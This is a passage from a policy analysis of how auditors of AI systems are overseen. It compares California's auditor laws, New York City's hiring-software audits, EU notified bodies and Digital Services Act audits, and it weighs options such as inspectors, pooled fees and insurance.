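A developer can also exaggerate in a round it knows will be audited, if it supplies so little evidence that the error could be due to chance. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests when the true figure is 85%. With 1,000 requests as evidence, the simulation's rule allows an error of about 2 percentage points, so the auditor would flag the claim. With only 100, the rule allows about 6 points, so the claim passes. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this.

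Burnat and Davidson also tested a rule under which the auditor checks every later round after finding one suspicious gap. The rule caught developers that always exaggerated. It failed against developers that knew the initial schedule and were honest in the scheduled rounds, because the auditor never found a first gap.

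## Laws and proposals for overseeing AI auditors

An overseer can read an auditor's files or repeat its tests only if a law or a contract gives it the right. California, New York City and the European Union have passed laws on audits of AI systems or online platforms. Under all of these laws, the audited company usually chooses and pays its auditor, and none of them requires an overseer to re-check audits at a set rate.

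| Law | Who checks the auditor | Penalty for the auditor | Who checks the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | A state agency, after a complaint | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general | Nobody named in the law |
| California, SB 813 | The same agency, when it grants or reviews an auditor's status | Suspension or loss of status | The legislature, which receives annual reports from auditors |
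| New York City, Local Law 144 | Nobody | None | The state comptroller, who reviewed the city's enforcement |
| EU, AI Act | A national authority, at no fixed rate | Loss of status, or a fine | The European Commission |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Nobody routinely, though the Commission can question auditors | A fine for misleading the Commission | EU courts |

### California's register and its verification organisations

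Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of auditors, and SB 813 creates an optional higher status, the "independent verification organisation", for those with proven expertise. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

The register covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That probably includes a check on whether a developer follows the safety framework that an earlier law, SB 53, requires it to publish, but probably not a voluntary study of how a model behaves, such as Apollo Research's work at OpenAI.

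An auditor registers by supplying its name, its certifications, the laws it audits under and its procedures, with trade secrets removed. It does not have to name its owners, funders or clients, so the register won't show whether it earns most of its income from one developer.

AB 1405 bars auditors from taking on a company if they have a tie to it, other than a reasonable fee, that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not review their own work or assign anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the previous 12 months. Evaluators may not seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but they may do so the day after it ends. An earlier draft would have made them wait a year. The final rule makes it harder to promise a job during the audit, but an evaluator who hopes for one still has a reason to be lenient.

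The auditor gives its report to the audited company and does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. The law does not require inspections, though these records would be useful to an inspector. The state's Government Operations Agency may investigate after somebody reports a violation. It can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct or contest the problem, but the law sets no fine.

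An agency that relies on complaints is very unlikely to expose a hidden finding. Suppose one hidden finding in five leads to a complaint, and the agency investigates half of the complaints and proves half of the cases it investigates. It would expose 5% of hidden findings. In the earlier example, hiding a finding is worth 100 to the developer and 30% of a side payment's value reaches the auditor, so the auditor can receive at most 30. If the developer faces no penalty, removal from the register would have to cost the auditor 600 to deter collusion. A small auditor's entire business might be worth less than that.

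AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees, who are the people most likely to complain. The auditor may not stop them from reporting violations or retaliate against those who do. The law treats accounting firms that follow their profession's own rules as meeting its independence standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The board has experience disciplining accountants, but it would need help to judge a test of a frontier model.

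SB 813 lets the agency examine an auditor more closely before granting it the higher status. Applicants must describe their methods and show that they have qualified staff and can manage conflicts of interest, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer may pay an auditor market rates but may not make the fee depend on the result. This prevents an explicit bonus for a clean report, but a developer that dislikes a report can still hire a different auditor next time.

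The agency must write procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its status. It must consider false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things. Each organisation reports annually on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding and governance, but does not have to submit its audits. The state will therefore probably learn more about the organisations' funding than about the quality of their testing.

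An earlier version of the bill gave the job to a specialised commission, which would have set a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law gives the job to the Government Operations Agency, which has many other duties.

### How a California audit could affect a lawsuit

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version of SB 813 that would have shielded developers from some lawsuits if they met an accredited organisation's standards. Under the law Newsom signed, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Mondaq finds the phrase's exact meaning unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

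This protects weak audits less than a licence that gives protection from liability, because a court can examine how careful the auditor was. The wording favours neither side, since a developer could cite a clean report and an injured person could cite a warning that the developer ignored. Because audits are voluntary, a developer that expects a harsh report has a reason not to commission an audit.

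### A faster timetable and the recommendations of November 2026

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought their deadlines forward in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The agency must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028, and open the register by 1 December 2027 instead of the start of 2029. The ban on unregistered auditors still takes effect on 1 January 2029. Auditors could therefore keep working without registration for 13 months after the register's new deadline.

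The order also asked the agency to recommend stronger laws and to advise whether verification organisations should work inside the largest developers. Newsom released the results on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the main proposals, under which the state would set minimum standards. Companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, so a developer could no longer avoid a harsh report by having no audit.

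California would license the auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or technical competence, according to CalMatters. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed auditors would turn the state's standards into tests and give regulators unredacted findings. Access to unredacted findings would fill a large gap in AB 1405. Officials could check whether a developer had redacted a trade secret or the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, without waiting for a complaint.

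The panel also asks the state to consider assigning auditors to developers. Assignment would be less effective against job offers than against promises of future contracts, and the officials making the assignments would become a target for lobbying. Re-auditing at a fixed rate would give officials a better basis for revoking a licence than complaints alone, but the governor's announcement doesn't mention it.

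A surcharge on audit fees could pay for re-audits, but the panel wants it to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If developers bought 20 audits a year at $1 million each, a 10% surcharge would raise $2 million. That would pay for about three to six re-audits of the shallowest kind, at the price Brundage and colleagues estimate. However the money is spent, the surcharge would also widen the price gap between a thorough audit and a cheap one.

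### Who would oversee California's overseer

A California overseer might become lenient to protect the local economy, as US state bank supervisors seem to have done. The state depends on the AI industry, and according to the executive order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. But California has shown some willingness to confront the industry. In the week Newsom released the recommendations, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents.

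People who advise on AI policy also move between government and the developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains how California should carry out SB 53 and calls for a stronger system of outside assessment. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the state's emergency services office, one has joined Anthropic and another OpenAI. These moves suggest that a state overseer would have trouble finding experts without such ties, though they are not evidence of favouritism.

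The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Supporters include Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit promoted the verification model, and AVERI, a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing and has asked Newsom to call a special session, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly, but in the statement CalMatters quotes, he singled out incident reporting and shutdown powers, so the rules on auditors may come later.

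### Illinois, Connecticut and the federal government

Illinois, by contrast, began by requiring audits. Its legislature passed SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. When California passed its laws later that year, Mondaq called it the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits. If so, Illinois requires developers to buy an audit every year but has no state body that inspects the auditors.

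A Connecticut law enacted in the spring lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five verification organisations, AI Frontiers reports. Their certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The limit of five makes the organisations easier to supervise, but it also reduces competition and makes it harder for the department to drop one.

The White House Accord has no second-level oversight of auditors. Because the agreement is voluntary, it gives no overseer the legal power to punish a careless auditor, so a developer could meet its promise of independent evaluation with even a superficial audit.

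The FRONTIER Act, a stricter proposal introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would report to federal overseers. The draft bill that preceded it would also have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. If a federal law included a similar suspension, state audit requirements could lapse before the federal overseers had hired enough staff to take over.

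### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has enforced an AI audit mandate, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions on hiring and promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

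The auditor must not have helped build or use the software, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor picks and pays the auditor. No agency registers the auditors, reads their files or punishes them for a bad audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law only against employers, who face fines of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

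*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined 391 employers and found published audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The others had not necessarily broken the law. The law may not apply if an employer concludes that a manager's judgement matters more than the software's score, and an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about hiring software in about two years. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, which failed to route three-quarters of them to the department. Rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved, so even a helpline that worked perfectly might receive few complaints.

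The comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies that the department had already checked. The department had found one violation, while the staff found at least 17 possible ones. If all 17 were real, the department had detected about 6% of them. Higher fines would have made little difference while the department missed most of the violations at the companies it examined.

California's register could have the same problem, because it also relies on complaints about work the public cannot inspect. The comptroller's review is also a good example of an inexpensive check on an overseer, in which other people re-examined cases the department had already examined. The comparison does not show whether the published bias audits were accurate, because the department's job was to check for the required audits and notices, not to redo the auditors' calculations.

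### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP scandal

For some products sold in the EU, such as lifts and pacemakers, the manufacturer hires a "notified body" to certify that the product meets legal requirements. Most notified bodies are private testing companies. Each country has a notifying authority that approves and monitors them, so the system has two levels of oversight.

It failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP's implants. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French health inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010.

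A German patient who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was not using approved silicone. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, and had to act only if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. TÜV Rheinland considered itself a victim of PIP's deception. Even without being bribed, an auditor can miss a fraud for years if it warns a company before each visit and looks only at what the company shows it.

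The EU responded by tightening checks on both manufacturers and the notified bodies that audit them. In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies visit manufacturers without warning at least once every three years. It also issued rules under which experts from the Commission and other countries join the national authority when it assesses a notified body, which reduced the risk that a country would be lenient with its own notified bodies. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made unannounced visits compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test samples.

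Fewer notified bodies qualified under the new regulation's stricter supervision. Partly because of this shortage, manufacturers waited so long for certificates that in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines for older devices. AI auditing has even fewer qualified organisations, so an overseer would have to introduce strict conditions gradually or help to train new auditors.

### Notified bodies under the AI Act

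The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires outside assessors called notified bodies to check a limited group of high-risk systems. These systems include biometric systems whose developers have not fully applied official standards, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need outside certification. The developer of a biometric system can normally choose any notified body. The body must be independent of the developer and give its records to the notifying authority on request.

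The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a body's approval. The Act also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover when a notified body breaks its obligations. California's laws contain nothing similar. If the Commission doubts a body's competence, it can investigate, and it can withdraw the approval itself if the national authority will not act.

The Act left out some of the reforms that followed the PIP scandal. Other countries and the Commission can object to a new body within a short period, but they don't send experts to assess it alongside the national authority, as they do for medical devices. The Act requires periodic audits of developers' quality systems, but none have to be unannounced. It also doesn't specify how many of a body's certificates the notifying authority should re-check.

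Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them themselves, and the Commission can also evaluate them or appoint independent experts to do so. The EU has not made private audits compulsory for frontier AI.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audits cover the companies' duties under the Act, such as assessing how their services, including recommendation algorithms, might harm users. The platform chooses its auditor. An auditor may not work for a platform for more than ten years in a row, accept a fee that depends on the result, or sell the platform related services in the 12 months before or after the audit.

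A platform that receives less than a fully positive opinion must explain within a month how it will respond to the recommendations. It must also publish the audit report, usually with some redactions. Readers can compare much more under these rules than under California's AB 1405, which allows reports to remain private.

Nobody licenses these auditors or routinely inspects their files. The Commission can ask them for information and fine them for misleading answers, but its main power is over the platforms. If its own investigation uncovers a violation that an auditor missed, it can fine the platform up to 6% of worldwide turnover. A careful platform may therefore want a strict auditor to warn it first. A platform that already knows about a violation and hopes the Commission will not find it has less reason to want one.

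### An inspector of auditors modelled on the PCAOB

The "auditor of auditors" proposed by Brundage and colleagues would have its own staff to inspect completed audits. The best argument for it is that such a body has worked in financial auditing, where most of the evidence suggests that PCAOB inspections improve audits. Developers could keep hiring their own auditors in the meantime, so a government could set up the overseer before changing how auditors are paid.

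The small number of frontier audits makes this model easier to run in one respect. The PCAOB has to choose a few hundred audits from thousands, but an overseer with 20 frontier audits a year could read the files for all of them. It would have no list of selected audits to leak, and could keep only its random sample of repeat tests secret. It would still need the right to demand access from developers for those tests.

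The main difficulty is political. The PCAOB has existed for more than two decades, yet it would have been abolished in 2025 but for a decision in the Senate. A new AI overseer would have fewer defenders, and its findings would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. A compulsory fee set by law would give it steadier funding, but a legislature could also repeal the fee.

### Competing private regulators

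Gillian Hadfield, who served on California's panel of experts, and Jack Clark propose regulatory markets, which would leave more of the work to licensed private regulators. Each developer would have to buy oversight from these regulators. AI Frontiers explains the reasoning behind such proposals: legislators understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance soon become outdated. Private regulators could compete to find better methods and change their tests as models change.

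Private regulators would also compete for developers' business, which is AI Frontiers' objection. A government could counter this by withdrawing the licence of any regulator whose clients had bad outcomes, but the worst outcomes are rare. Suppose a lax regulator and a strict one have five clients each, and the chance of a serious accident in a year is 1% for each client of the lax regulator and 0.5% for each client of the strict one. After ten years, the lax regulator would have a 61% chance of having had no serious accidents among its clients, compared with 78% for the strict one. The government could not tell which regulator was lax from accident records alone. It would also have to inspect the regulators' work, which would make the proposal much more like a PCAOB for AI.

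### Testing by public bodies

A government could also test models itself and rely less on private auditors. The US road safety agency already crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the industry has largely policed itself. A public tester doesn't depend on developers for fees or future contracts. If it had the legal power to demand access, it wouldn't need their goodwill either.

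The US already has a federal body for testing AI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it relies on voluntary cooperation. Associated Press reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. That would pay for roughly 17 to 33 of the shallowest audits if the centre spent the money on nothing else. By around May it said it had carried out about 40 evaluations, according to Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*, but officials did not name the models, so the public has little means of judging the work.

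Political control is a more serious objection than the budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think a closer link to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. A government tester answers to people who may want a model released for economic or military reasons. It has no overseer unless a legislature or an independent inspector can see its unpublished results.

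Secret requirements can also make public testing arbitrary. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of up to 30 days before a model's release and said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the review became a licensing system anyway. He points out that the administration revoked public access to one Anthropic model and that OpenAI appeared to have limited access to another model at the government's request, while nobody knew what a developer had to do to gain approval. Ball's employer has an interest in the matter, but an auditor or overseer would have the same complaint, because nobody can check whether a tester applied a standard correctly if the standard is secret or does not exist.

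### Pooled fees

Developers could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors, one of the arrangements Anthropic favours in the long run. The fund would stop developers from using fees to reward lenient auditors, and would let a small evaluator work for a large company without depending on that company's money. The Gujarat experiment supports central payment only when combined with random assignment and re-checks.

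A pool does little by itself if developers still choose their auditors. An auditor that loses an engagement over a harsh report loses the same income whether the developer or the pool was paying. Someone other than the developer, such as the pool's administrators, therefore has to assign the work. Contributions also have to be compulsory. If one developer supplies half of a voluntary pool, auditors know that it could withdraw after a harsh report and halve the next year's budget.

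Whoever runs the fund takes over some of the power that developers now have over auditors. An administrator who prefers cheap or uncontroversial audits could fund only those. The fund would need published rules for choosing auditors, and someone outside the fund would have to check whether it followed them.

### Insurers with their own money at risk

A proposal in AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer would have to pay for the resulting accidents, so it would have a financial reason to commission careful audits, re-check doubtful ones without being ordered to, and charge risky developers more. Credit rating agencies lacked such a stake before 2008.

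The insurer's incentive is limited by the loss it might have to cover. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. An audit that halves the risk saves the insurer an average of $500,000 a year, about the price of one shallow audit. The same audit saves the public an average of $50 million a year. The insurer would therefore have no financial reason to pay for most of the testing the public needs. It would also pay nothing for harm that a court did not attribute to the developer.

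Raising the limit would help until no insurer could afford to offer the policy. Governments could then cover the largest losses, but they would have to watch the insurers closely, because an insurer that does not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to look for the risk of one. Insurance is better suited to moderate and fairly frequent harms, such as data leaks or faulty software, where claims arrive often enough for an insurer to learn which auditors to trust.
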